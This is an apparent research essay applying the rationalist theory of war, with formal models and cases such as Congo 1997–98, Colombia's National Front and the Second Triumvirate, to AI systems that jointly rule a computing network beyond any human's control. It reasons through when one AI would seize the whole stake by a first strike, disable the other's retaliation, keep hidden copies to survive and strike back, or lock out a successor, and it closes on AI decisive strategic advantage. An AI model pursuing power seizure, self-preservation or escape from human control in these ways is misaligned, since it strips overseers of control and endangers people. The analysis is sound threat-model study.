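# Offense Dominance, First Strikes and the Stability of Shared Rule Between AI Systems

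## How the cost of war keeps a shared arrangement stable

In the study of war, offense dominance is a condition in which attacking and taking is easier or takes fewer resources than defending and holding. Political scientists have long argued over whether it makes wars more likely. The argument now extends to advanced AI, which might make a sudden and decisive attack feasible where it was not before.

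The question matters most for parties that jointly control something valuable and have no stronger party to enforce their agreement. Call these parties co-rulers and what they control the shared stake, which may be a territory, a government, an economy or a stock of computing power. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each operate half of a network of data centres, and no company or government can overrule either of them any longer. A would gain from having all of the machines. But if A tried to take them, B would cut power, wipe disks and lock A out of whatever sites it could. The fight would ruin a good part of the network, and A might lose its own half. If A expects fighting to leave it with less than it holds now, it stays at peace, even if it distrusts B and no court exists to hear a complaint. That expected loss from attacking is the deterrent floor, the restraint that remains when trust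 and institutions have failed.

Economists and political scientists worked out the theory of this restraint for states, and much of the writing that applies it to AI still includes states or humans among the parties. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses it to argue that one state might attack another that is close to building superintelligence. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies it to a conflict between AI systems and people. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* is closer to the case of AI systems that rule together, since its examples of what they might bargain over include how to allocate computing power and what specification to use for a successor they train jointly. The mathematics doesn't require the parties to be states, but applying it to two AI systems does assume that each weighs gains against losses, acts as a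 single party and cares about keeping what it has.

### Offense dominance, first-strike advantage and decisiveness

The phrase "offensive advantage" covers at least three properties of a conflict, and they have different effects on co-rulers.

The usual definition of offense dominance comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote in 1978 that offense has the advantage when it is "easier to destroy the other's army and take its territory" than to defend one's own. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (James Fearon, 1997) makes this more exact by subtracting the value to a party of defending against an attack from the value to the same party of attacking. Anything that raises the difference tips the balance toward offense. Since the measure compares two roles, it does not measure strength. German commanders in the 1930s worked out how to use tanks before their rivals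 did, which made Germany more likely to win, but whether tanks favoured offense depends on how well Germany would have done as the defender with the same tanks and doctrine.

First-strike advantage is a narrower concept that measures how much a party improves its chance of winning by attacking first instead of waiting for the other side to attack. If A would have a 90% chance of winning the data centres by attacking first and a 10% chance if B attacked first, the first-strike advantage is 0.8.

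Decisiveness is how much an edge in power or timing determines who wins outright. Economists commonly write it as an exponent, m. If A puts twice as much effort into fighting as B does, A's odds of winning are 2^m to 1. If m is 0.5, the odds are about 1.4 to 1, so A wins 59 per cent of the time. If m is 3, they are 8 to 1, so A wins 89 per cent of the time. Hirshleifer (1995) concluded in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* that an order without a ruler, in which each party splits its resources between producing and fighting, lasts only while decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum for survival.

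Hirshleifer treated each party as a single actor, but Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, allowed for a collective action problem inside each group, where every member would rather leave the fighting to the others. With that change, the order survived high decisiveness as well. It is not obvious which model suits AI co-rulers. A system made up of many copies with one goal would presumably have little free-riding, which would put it closer to Hirshleifer's model, where high decisiveness breaks the order down.

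Each of these properties can occur without the others. A war that wrecks the land it is fought on favours the attacker, who fights on someone else's land, but striking first may not improve either side's chance of winning. If the stronger side always wins, whoever starts the war, the contest is highly decisive but moving first gives no advantage. The same weapon can also create or remove a first-strike advantage, depending on where its owner keeps it. Fearon gives the example of nuclear weapons, which favour offense if they are on bombers crowded onto exposed airfields and defense if an enemy cannot destroy them in a surprise attack.

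### Fearon's model

War is wasteful, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the stake it would produce and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they sometimes fail to do so, and illustrates the puzzle with two people who must divide $100. If they cannot agree, they can fight at a cost of $20 each, and each then has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them, and any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight would. The set of divisions that every party prefers to fighting is called the bargaining range. Here it is $40 wide, which equals the combined cost of the fight.

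In that example, it makes no difference who attacks first. To add timing, suppose the shared stake is worth 1, and A holds a share x of it while B holds 1 − x. A wins a war with probability p_f if A attacks first and p_s if B does, and the winner takes the whole stake. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, in the same units as the stake.

If A attacks, A expects p_f − c_A. A therefore keeps the peace only if x > p_f − c_A. If B attacks, B wins with probability 1 − p_s and expects 1 − p_s − c_B. B keeps the peace only if 1 − x > 1 − p_s − c_B, which is the same as x < p_s + c_B. Both conditions hold together only when

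p_f − c_A < x < p_s + c_B.

A share that satisfies this is stable, because neither side gains by attacking. Such a share exists only if the first-strike advantage, p_f − p_s, is smaller than the combined cost of war, c_A + c_B. The width of the stable interval is the combined cost minus the first-strike advantage. The table shows five cases.

| Case | p_f | p_s | Cost to each side | Stable shares for A |
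|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing makes no difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Modest first-strike advantage | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Same advantage, A stronger | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Large first-strike advantage | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.15 | none |
| Large advantage, costlier war | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

If two co-rulers hold half each and the first-strike advantage is modest, A expects 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 from attacking, against the 0.5 it already has, so the deterrent floor is only 0.05. With the large advantage and the same costs, A expects 0.75 from attacking and there is no floor. Each side would need at least 0.75 to stay at peace, and there is only 1 to share. Raising the cost of war to 0.45 for each side brings what A expects from attacking back to 0.45 and restores the stable shares of the modest case. In this model, either a smaller reward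 for going first or a costlier war can keep the peace, and one can make up for a shortfall in the other.

In the third case, a difference in strength alone moves the stable interval without narrowing it. An equal split would fail because A could expect 0.65 from attacking, but a split of 70 to 30 in A's favor would hold. Writers on AI call the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one party to dominate all others despite their resistance. If A were certain to win no matter who moved first, but would lose 0.15 by attacking, B could still hold a share of up to 0.15, which would keep the peace but hardly amount to shared rule.

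The costs in the model are relative to the stake. Fearon points out that c_A would be large for a party with little to gain from winning, even if the war did it little damage. The costs can therefore become too small to keep the arrangement stable even if the weapons don't change. Suppose the data centres double in value while the damage from a war stays the same. Costs of 0.15 each become 0.075 each, and their sum falls from 0.3 to 0.15. That is less than the modest first-strike advantage of 0.2, so no share is stable. Co-rulers of a fast-growing economy would be in this position unless the potential damage from a war grew with the economy.

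The fourth case is a commitment problem, in which a deal better for all than war fails because someone would later gain by breaking it. Suppose that if both sides attack at the same moment, each wins half the time. Each then expects 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, so both would prefer an even split of the stake, which gives each 0.5. Any division that gives each side between 0.35 and 0.65 is better for both than this war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, stresses that because fighting is costly, agreements that both sides prefer to it exist even when first-strike advantages are large. But A knows that B could get 0.75 by breaking an even split, so A cannot rely on B's promise to keep it. A has the same incentive to break it.

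Fearon's other main reason why rational parties fight is that they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. The calculations above assume that both sides know the true odds. If each of the two people dividing $100 felt sure of winning, each would value the fight at $80 and no split could satisfy both. They could show each other their strength, but a party that reveals how it would win may spoil its plan, and a weak party has reason to bluff. Goldstein expects this problem to be worse between humans and AI systems, because the capabilities of AI systems are hard to measure and their workings are hard to interpret. Two AI systems might understand each other better than people can understand either.

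The model also assumes that the stake can be divided finely. Computing power meets that condition about as well as anything does, but the values of a jointly trained successor may not. Fearon doubts that indivisible issues explain many wars, because parties can pay each other compensation, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Powell objects that the loser of a lottery must accept the result, and if nobody can make the loser do so, the indivisible issue is also a commitment problem.

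### Two gunslingers and no sheriff

Fearon explains the fourth case with a story about two gunslingers who live in the same town. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight that might kill him. Both would therefore be better off with a bargain to leave each other alone than with a gunfight. But unless the town has an effective sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise, because each knows the other would shoot him in the back if he got the chance.

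Fearon concludes that when one side can eliminate the other by striking first, the prospect of future dealings cannot sustain cooperation, however much weight the parties give to the future. People who expect to deal with each other for years usually find a way to cooperate, and the standard explanation is conditional cooperation, of which tit-for-tat is the best-known form: I cooperate as long as you do, and if you cheat me today, I retaliate tomorrow. This threat deters cheating only if the victim can still carry it out, and a gunslinger who has been shot in the back cannot.

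Under the payoffs Fearon uses for wars over many periods, a longer future can make peace harder to keep. Let the stake yield 1 in every period, and let each party value the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. Holding a share x forever is worth x/(1 − δ). Attacking first is worth p_f/(1 − δ) − c_A, since the winner keeps the whole stake forever and the cost of the war falls only once. Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that A keeps the peace only if x > p_f − (1 − δ)c_A. The more patient A is, the less the cost of the war counts. With δ at 0.9, a cost of 0.15 counts for only 0.015, and even the modest first-strike advantage in the table leaves no stable share. This result assumes that the damage is a single loss. If a war permanently ruined part of the stake, that damage would count in full however patient the parties were.

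Repeated dealing still deters smaller offences. If A quietly takes some of B's computing time, B survives, notices and can take some back. Co-rulers may therefore treat each other well in everyday matters for a long time and still learn little about what either would do with a chance to eliminate the other. How well the gunslinger analogy fits also depends on whether an AI system can be eliminated at all. One that keeps hidden copies of itself might return after losing everything and retaliate, in which case tit-for-tat would apply to it again.

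### Three meanings of offensive advantage

Only one kind of offensive advantage produces this commitment problem. Fearon distinguishes three kinds, and the model gives a different result for each.

In the first meaning, a party is more likely to win if it attacks (p_f) than if it defends (p_s). The gap between the two can leave the parties with no stable share.

In the second case, attacking costs less than defending but doesn't change the odds of winning. Suppose A and B each win half of all wars no matter who starts, and war costs the attacker 0.05 and the defender 0.40. A compares its share with what it expects from attacking, 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. B makes the same comparison, so every share from 0.45 to 0.55 is stable. The defender's cost doesn't affect this range because, as Fearon (1997) explains, a party can choose to attack but cannot choose to be the defender, so only the value of attacking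 sets the limits of a peaceful settlement. Lowering the cost of attacking narrows the range, which shrinks to the single point 0.5 only when attacking costs nothing.

The third meaning is about variance. Some technologies make total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemates and small gains less likely, without favouring whoever moves first. This makes war less attractive to a party that cares most about survival. Fearon gives an example in which a party values a share x of the territory at the square root of x, so losing its last piece matters far more to it than gaining an extra one. If war ends in total victory or elimination with equal chances, its expected value is 0.5, the same as the value of a peaceful share of 0.25. If a stalemate at half the territory is a third, equally likely outcome, the expected value rises to 0.57, equivalent to a peaceful share of 0.32. With two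 such parties, and ignoring the costs of fighting, the greater variance of all-or-nothing war widens the bargaining range from between 0.32 and 0.68 to between 0.25 and 0.75.

Fearon thinks the history of Europe fits this argument better than the usual view that offense dominance causes war. Between 1648 and 1789, an age of sieges and attrition, great powers fought each other in 20 wars, or 0.14 a year. Between 1815 and 1913, when armies moved faster and battles were more decisive, they fought 4, or 0.04 a year. The median length of a war involving at least one great power fell from four years to under ten months. He calls the evidence mixed, since two other facts favour the usual view: neighbours fight far more often than distant states, and the great powers have not fought a major war with each other since nuclear weapons appeared. Fearon also infers offense dominance from short and decisive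 wars, and he concedes that a technology could make wars short and decisive without helping attackers more than defenders. The comparison is therefore better evidence about variance than about first-strike advantage. A new technology often raises both. Railways and better supply systems made total defeat more likely and also rewarded the side that moved first, and Fearon notes that these effects change the bargaining range in opposite directions.

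The argument from variance also requires a party that dislikes risk. A party that cares only about its average share gets 0.5 from either kind of war and is indifferent between them, while one that enjoys risk would prefer the riskier war. Suppose each side has a large first-strike advantage of 0.9 against 0.1 and a cost of war of 0.2, so that attacking is worth 0.7. Co-rulers who care only about averages would attack, because an even split is worth only 0.5 to them. Co-rulers with Fearon's square-root preferences would barely keep the split, which is worth 0.707 to them. Fearon finds it plausible that leaders dislike such gambles, because they normally want to keep their territory and power. There is no comparable reason to assume this of an AI system, whose attitude to risk would depend on how its developers trained it.

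### Retaliation, preemption and prevention

In the last case in the table, a higher cost of war restored stability. The best-known way to raise that cost is a second-strike capability, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage after absorbing an attack. It works even if the victim is sure to lose. A may still win nine times in ten by striking first, but if B's surviving forces can then destroy much of what A has won and much of what it already had, c_A is high and A stays at peace. Fearon adds that secure forces of this kind make states less sensitive to changes in the military balance, because a lead in numbers no longer protects a state from retaliation.

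A counterforce strike is an attack on the opponent's means of retaliation. If it works, it raises the chance of victory and lowers the cost of attacking. Suppose the whole cost of 0.45 in the last row comes from retaliation, and each side then acquires a counterforce strike that prevents retaliation only two times in three. The expected cost falls to 0.15, which returns the parties to the fourth row, where no share is stable.

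Fear of attack can lead to war even where stable shares exist. In the second row of the table, an even split gives each party 0.5 and attacking gives it 0.45, so each prefers peace as long as it expects peace. But if A becomes convinced that B is about to strike, waiting gives A only 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25. If simultaneous attacks leave the odds even, attacking at the same moment as B gives A 0.35, so A does better to attack, although it would have preferred peace. An attack made to forestall an expected strike is called preemptive.

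A small chance of facing an aggressor can be enough to make a party expect an attack. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) models two parties who each know their own cost of attacking but not the other's. A few possible opponents have such low costs that they would attack regardless of what they expected the other to do. The rest want only security and would attack only if they expected an attack. Among these, the ones with the lowest costs strike first for fear of the few. That gives those with somewhat higher costs a reason to strike, and so on upward. If the parties are uncertain enough about each other, and if nobody's costs are so high that they would hold back when expecting an attack, this fear spreads to everyone and war is certain, even when the chance of meeting one of the few is close to zero. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap. It requires a first-strike advantage,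 though Fearon doubts that preemption has been the main cause of many wars.

A preventive attack is meant to forestall a future loss of relative power, and the attacker need not believe that anyone is planning to strike it. In Fearon's account, the declining party fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger. The rival would like to avoid war by promising restraint, but it cannot bind itself to keep the promise after the balance has shifted. Powell argues that preemptive and preventive attacks come from the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. With a first-strike advantage, the shift happens at the moment of attack, because a party that could have won with probability p_f by striking first has only probability p_s of winning once the other side has struck.

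## What the record of human co-rulers shows

If the deterrent floor works as the model suggests, whether shared rule lasts should depend on whether a co-ruler that loses its place can strike back hard. Human governments offer some evidence on this, because rival factions have often run a state together while each kept its own soldiers. Johnson (2020) notes that research on the terms of peace settlements treats power-sharing as particularly unstable and prone to slide back into violence. One explanation for the cases that lasted is that a war for sole control would have been slow, costly and indecisive, though evidence from Africa supports only part of this explanation.

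### Coups from inside and rebellions from outside

A ruler who governs alongside the leaders of a rival ethnic group can lose power to them in a coup or, after expelling them from the government, in a civil war. Roessler (2016) calls this the coup-civil war trap, because sharing power lowers the risk of civil war but gives rivals better means of taking the state. A coup "can occur undetected and succeed in only a few hours", as the political scientist Jack Paine puts it, whereas rebels usually have to fight their way to the capital.

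The risk of a coup comes from joint control of the army. Suppose two factions each command half of the garrison in the capital. Their troops use the same barracks and roads, so the faction that moves first can arrest the other's officers before they can give an order. Such a large first-strike advantage can leave co-rulers with no stable way to share power. Precautions make matters worse. A president who puts a cousin in charge of the palace guard is safer from a coup, but he can also arrest his partners more easily, and they can't tell whether he means to protect himself or to move against them. Hendrix, reviewing Roessler's work, describes how members of a ruling coalition build personal followings in the security services because none of them can credibly promise not to seize power, and how this gives the others a reason to strike first.

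Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, tests this account on sub-Saharan Africa. He combines the Ethnic Power Relations data, which record ethnic groups' access to central government, with his own data on the ethnicity of people who plotted coups and rebellions. He finds that when rulers exclude an ethnic group, they lower the risk of a coup but raise the risk of civil war. Rulers are also significantly more likely to exclude the allies who conspired with them to take power than to exclude other groups in the government. In the first three years after a purge, these former co-conspirators and members of their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they were represented at the top of the regime.

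The sixteenfold figure is a ratio, so we can't tell from it alone how often purges led to war. Rulers also presumably purge the allies they trust least, some of whom may already have been preparing to fight, so part of the increase might have come without a purge. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that the prospect of a long war is enough to hold a shared government together. These rulers purged their partners even though civil war became much more likely, apparently because they were more afraid of a quick attack from inside the government.

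Roessler and Ohls (2018), in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States*, argue that rulers accept that danger and go on sharing power only when the ruling group and its rival could each credibly threaten to retake the state if the other shut them out. A strong rival makes exclusion too dangerous, so the ruler reluctantly lives with the risk of a coup. The ruling group's strength discourages the rival from attempting one, because the ruler's supporters could also retake power. If either group is too weak to make that threat, the arrangement does not enforce itself.

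Roessler and Ohls look at how power is distributed in society, whereas earlier scholars had emphasised outside mediators and strong formal institutions. They treat civil war as a contest for the capital, so a group's prospects depend on whether it can project force there. This favours large groups that live nearby. A group in a remote border region may resist the government for decades without ever threatening to replace it. They support the argument with statistical evidence and case studies, mainly from weak states in sub-Saharan Africa.

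This result fits the deterrent floor well, but it changes what has to be slow and difficult. Even if the first blow is quick and easy, the coup isn't worthwhile if the losers keep a population outside the palace from which they can raise an army and return, which amounts to a second-strike capability. An ethnic group has such a base because a coup removes its leaders from office but leaves most of its members where they were. Two AI systems that ran only on the machines they shared would have nothing comparable, so the finding would apply to them only if each kept some means of retaliation out of the other's reach.

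Cause and effect are also hard to separate. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* points out that a government's decision to share power depends on how threatening its challenger is, so comparing governments that share with governments that don't mixes the effects of sharing with the effects of the threat that led to it. Roessler and Ohls are less exposed to this problem because they use the threat to explain sharing, and the size and location of an ethnic group change slowly. Still, large groups near a capital may differ from remote ones in other ways that could encourage sharing without any fear of war, such as trading more with the ruling group or holding more of the jobs that a government needs to fill.

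### How sharing power arms the partner

Giving a rival a share of the government often also gives them the means to attack it. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, gives the example of Chad, where a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties and called for them to merge their armies. Before the armies merged, the minister of defence used his own troops to attack the government, and by 1982 he had won.

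In Paine's model, a ruler bargains over many periods with an opposition that can threaten revolt only in some of them. The ruler could pay off the opposition whenever it is dangerous, but would have no reason to keep paying afterward. If dangerous periods are rare, the opposition wants something permanent. Sharing power guarantees the opposition a minimum income in every period. It also raises the opposition's chance of winning a later revolt, which Paine calls the threat-enhancing effect.

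The opposition can't credibly promise not to use its new strength. If the increase in strength is large enough, the ruler refuses to share and accepts an immediate revolt, since he would rather fight now than bargain later from a weaker position. This resembles the preventive motive described earlier, except that the ruler's own concession would cause the shift in power. Fighting can break out even when the ruler is willing to share. An opposition that expects a good offer later may settle for a temporary payment now, which tempts the ruler to postpone the offer. For some parameter values in the model, each side then chooses partly at random, and sometimes the ruler withholds a deal in the same period that the opposition decides to revolt.

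Arming the partner can also help keep the peace. In an extension of the model, the ruler gets occasional chances to cancel the deal, for instance by dismissing ministers or shutting down parliament, and he gets fewer chances when the opposition is stronger. Under some conditions the deal holds only because the opposition has this extra strength. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) call a partner's coercive power a "double-edged sword" because it lets the partner both defend its share and overthrow the ruler.

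What the partners share determines which effect is larger. A seat on a budget committee gives its holder little to attack with, but half of a computing network gives an AI system both its income and much of what it would use in a fight. Paine's problem would therefore probably be worse in a shared network than in a cabinet.

### Kabila's break with his Rwandan allies

Congo's government of 1997–98 shows what an attack from inside can look like, and that the prospect of retaliation may do little to prevent one. In *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, Roessler tests his theory across thirty-five countries and treats the government's collapse as a "typical case" of failed bargaining between former co-conspirators. *Why Comrades Go to War* (Roessler and Verhoeven 2017) reconstructs the events from hundreds of interviews with participants. Wondo Omanyundu (2017) republished an extract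 about the break between the former co-conspirators as *How a Dispute Between Comrades in Congo Sparked Africa's Deadliest War*.

In May 1997 a rebel alliance overthrew Mobutu Sese Seko, who had ruled Congo for 32 years. Laurent-Désiré Kabila became president, and James Kabarebe, the Rwandan officer who had run the military campaign, became chief of staff of the new Congolese army, so an ally with foreign backing commanded the president's troops. By mid-1998 the two men were arguing over how to restructure the army and how to stop insurgents from crossing into Rwanda, and weapons checks had become common even at meetings of the Council of Ministers.

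Kabila dismissed Kabarebe in July and then went to Cuba. While he was away, rumours spread that Kabarebe meant to shoot down his plane on its return. Near midnight on 27 July, less than two days after Kabila got back, state television announced that he had ended the Rwandan military presence. The order gave foreign troops 48 hours to leave. According to African Arguments' *Africa's Great War Internal Dynamics*, Kabila designed the move to catch the Rwandans off guard, and Roessler and Verhoeven call it a pre-emptive strike in their chapter's title.

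It got the Rwandan troops out of the capital but did not disarm them. On 2 August the Congolese army's best brigade, which was loyal to Kabarebe, rebelled in the east. Kabarebe commandeered civilian planes and flew a force nearly 2,000 kilometres to Kitona, near the Atlantic coast, to take Kinshasa from the west. Stejskal describes the operation as extremely risky but potentially decisive. Kabila fled to his home region, and the city nearly fell before Angolan and Zimbabwean aircraft and mechanised troops stopped the attack. The war went on until 2003 and drew in nine governments. Estimates of the death toll range from three to six million, with most deaths caused by disease and hunger.

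Kabila must have known that Rwanda had its own army next door. Retaliation was likely and came within a week, but the prospect did not deter him. If he believed the rumours, expelling the Rwandans and risking war could have seemed safer than letting them stay and risking murder. The deaths of millions of civilians need not have weighed much in either side's decision, because in the bargaining model, losses from war count only to the extent that they fall on the party that decides or on something it cares about.

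Kabila tried to end the partnership overnight, and Kabarebe tried to end the war in days. The war became long and indecisive because other states intervened, which neither man could be sure of in July. Its eventual length and cost could not have deterred anyone who expected it to be quick.

Other explanations give less weight to the fear of a first strike. Reyntjens describes the coalition against Mobutu as inherently fragile because its members had little in common except their enemy. Kabila then failed to give his eastern sponsors the security they wanted, and he had to show ingratitude to them to be accepted as a legitimate leader at home. Verhoeven and Roessler themselves, in *Why Comrades Go to War*, put much of the blame on the lack of institutions to settle disputes and divide the spoils. These accounts explain why the allies had so much to quarrel about, but the fear of a coup may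 better explain why the expulsion was secret and hasty. However, the evidence for that fear comes largely from interviews with participants, and people on both sides had reason to present their actions as self-defence.

### Two settlements in which rivals took turns

Rivals can take turns holding an office that can't be divided, such as bishop or president. The two settlements below followed destructive wars that neither side had won outright, and both lasted.

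The Thirty Years' War left Catholics and Protestants with competing claims to Osnabrück, a small territory in north-west Germany whose bishop was also its secular ruler. The peace treaties of 1648 made them take turns. A Catholic bishop elected by the cathedral chapter would rule for life, followed by a Protestant prince from the house of Brunswick-Lüneburg. The alternation continued through three Catholics and three Protestants, until the territory lost its independence in 1802–03.

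The memory of the war may well have helped, but the bishops were not co-rulers in the strict sense used here. The Holy Roman Emperor and the imperial courts had authority over them, and France and Sweden had guaranteed the peace. Osnabrück was also a small prize compared with the risk of reopening a settlement that covered much of Europe. The deal also removed some temptation to cheat. Each bishop ruled until he died, so he could not prolong his own rule by cheating, although his side could still have tried to keep the office.

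Colombia's National Front is a harder test. Fighting between supporters of the Liberal and Conservative parties killed about 200,000 people from the late 1940s onward, and in 1953 General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla took power. The party leaders then agreed to remove him and govern together, and voters approved the power-sharing arrangement in 1957. From 1958 to 1974 the parties alternated in the presidency every four years and divided seats in Congress and the cabinet equally. Every president handed over to the other party on schedule, although each still formally commanded the army when his term ended.

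The earlier bloodshed gave both parties reason to avoid another war. They had also just lost power to a general, and renewed fighting might have brought in another. Because representation was equal, the party without the presidency still held half of the government and had less to fear from waiting four years. But the peace was limited. The pact reserved power for two parties, and in the 1960s left-wing guerrilla movements emerged that would fight the state for decades.

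We cannot separate the harm of war from these other causes in either case, and both cases are on the list because they worked. Chad's 1979 agreement also followed a civil war that nobody had won, and it failed within a few years. Taking turns would have a further weakness for AI systems, because a president cannot rewrite the whole state in four years, but a system with sole control of a computing network might need much less time to lock out its successor.

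### A model of ruling groups with two or three members

Mark Antony, Octavian and Lepidus took joint control of the Roman state in 43 BC as the Second Triumvirate, but the arrangement broke down. In 36 BC Octavian moved against Lepidus, who was clearly the weakest, while Antony stayed out of it. Octavian then turned on Antony and defeated him. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models this kind of sequence, in which allies remove one rival and then fight each other. Its main example is the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death. Stalin first allied with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and finally expelled Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky.

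In the model, each member has a share of total power and, as long as there is peace, receives the same share of the benefits of ruling. If a fight breaks out, a side with combined power a beats a side with combined power d with probability

a^α / (a^α + d^α).

The losers get nothing. The exponent α measures decisiveness, like m in the previous section, but it applies to the power each side already has rather than the effort it chooses to make.

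If two members hold 60 and 40 per cent of the power and α is 2, the stronger wins with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. It receives 0.60 in peace, so it gains about 0.09 by fighting. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

| α | Stronger side's chance of winning | Gain from fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
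| 8 | 0.96 | 0.36 |

Two-member rule is fragile because one member gains by attacking unless α is exactly 1 or the members are equally strong. When α is above 1, fighting exaggerates the stronger member's advantage, so the stronger member attacks. When α is below 1, the weaker member attacks because fighting gives it more than its peaceful share. Polborn and Polborn think values of 1 or more are probably more realistic.

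Their basic model does not include losses from fighting. Suppose we extend it so that the stronger side loses 0.10 if it fights. At α = 2, it would gain only 0.09 by attacking, so it keeps the peace, but at α = 3 it would gain 0.17, so it attacks. Attacking becomes worthwhile at an α of about 2.1. A technology that made conflict more decisive could therefore end a stable arrangement even if war remained just as destructive and neither side became stronger.

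That conclusion also assumes that the members can't make side payments to avoid a fight. In the model, a member with 60 per cent of the power gets 60 per cent of the benefits, even when it could expect 77 per cent from a war. Real co-rulers might renegotiate. With α at 3 and a cost of 0.10 to each side, both would prefer peace at any division that gave the stronger member between 67 and 87 per cent. Because moving first brings no advantage here, greater decisiveness only shifts the range of stable divisions, as a difference in strength did in Fearon's model.

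Side payments help less if the payment is a source of power, as it was in Paine's model. Suppose the two members divide computing power between them and fight with it. If the weaker one gives up enough to bring the split to 77/23, the stronger one's chance of winning at α = 3 rises to 97 per cent, and it has reason to demand more. If the cost is still 0.10 and each side's power always equals its share, the stronger side is content only when its share is below about 55 per cent or has reached about 90 per cent. Near-equal partners could keep the peace, but a moderate imbalance would lead to war or to a series of concessions that left the weaker side with very little.

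### Why a third member sometimes helps

Polborn and Polborn build on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, in which the stronger side always wins. Suppose three members have 45, 35 and 20 per cent of the power. Any two of them could remove the third. But if the members with 35 and 20 removed the strongest, the one with 35 would then remove its partner. The member with 20 foresees this and refuses to join. The weaker partner in either of the other two alliances refuses for the same reason, so their distrust of one another keeps all three in power.

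The argument can extend to larger groups. With powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3, any alliance that includes the strongest member ends with that member eliminating everyone else. The other three have a combined power of 21 and could defeat the strongest together, but the member with 11 could then eliminate the remaining two. Members who would lose in the second round therefore do not agree to the first. This restraint can fail when two members are exactly equal. If the powers are 30, 30 and 40, the two weaker members can remove the strongest and then have equal prospects against each other, so each can expect half of the benefits instead of 30 per cent.

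This stability becomes rare once chance affects who wins. In the earlier example, the members hold 45, 35 and 20 per cent. If α is 2 and the two strongest attack the weakest together, they win 94 per cent of the time. The member with 35 per cent then has a 38 per cent chance of beating its ally. Its overall chance of winning is just over 0.35, slightly more than its share in peace, so it joins the attack even though its ally will probably destroy it. Three equal members are less stable still. At α = 2, any two of them can attack the third, win 80 per cent of the time, and then have an even chance against each other. Each attacker's overall chance is therefore 0.40, compared with a one-third share in peace.

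When decisiveness is high, the weaker partner in such an alliance has almost no chance in the second round, so it is not tempted to join. But in this model a member can also attack without anyone's agreement, which creates a different danger. If the middle member attacks the strongest, the weakest can no longer choose peace. It can stay out and most likely face the strongest alone, or join the middle member and face a somewhat weaker opponent later. When α is high enough, the weakest joins, and the middle member attacks because it expects this.

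Polborn and Polborn find that groups of three are stable only at intermediate values of α, and then only for a small set of power distributions in which the members differ substantially in strength. No groups are stable when α is below 1, and practically none are when it is above 20. If one member is stronger than the other two combined, it attacks them whenever α exceeds 1. The model makes peace easier to sustain by assuming that a member who declines to start a fight expects peace to continue. Polborn and Polborn also prove that if every member is certain to get at least one turn to start a conflict, no order of moves makes any additional distribution stable.

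The fall of the Second Triumvirate of Octavian, Antony and Lepidus seems to fit the case in which the strongest member attacks the weakest and the third stays out. The fit is loose because the model holds the winner's power fixed after a victory, whereas Octavian took over Lepidus's legions and was stronger by the time he fought Antony. The three men had also lost the enemies who gave them a reason to cooperate. Julius Caesar's assassins were defeated in 42 BC, and Sextus Pompey, who had controlled Sicily, in 36 BC. Removing Lepidus took little fighting because his soldiers deserted him, which supports the premise that easy victories endanger shared rule. But the prospect of heavy losses did not prevent the war against Antony, which was a major one.

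A higher cost of war can even make a group of three less stable. Polborn and Polborn give an example in which the members hold 50, 40 and 10 per cent of the power and α is 2.2. If war has no cost, the strongest member gains nothing by attacking the weakest, because the middle member would help the victim. By the model's formula, the middle member gets about 0.48 by helping and 0.40 by staying out. The two defenders together match the attacker's strength, so the attacker has an even chance of winning, which is no better than the half it already holds.

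Now suppose that each battle destroys part of what the members share, from about 3 per cent in a very lopsided fight to half in an even one. If the strongest member attacks the weakest, the middle member gets 0.44 by staying out and 0.20 by helping the weakest, so it stays out. It also has less to fear afterwards, because a war between the two survivors would be too destructive for either to want, and so it no longer needs the weakest as an ally. The strongest can therefore attack the weakest and expect 0.525, slightly more than it had in peace, and the weakest loses its place.

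## The case that advanced AI makes a sudden seizure feasible

Kabarebe flew troops across Congo to try to win his war in days, but failed because Angolan and Zimbabwean forces had time to stop him. Several writers on AI argue that a sufficiently advanced system could win before anyone had time to intervene or retaliate. The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined it as an advantage large enough for complete world domination.

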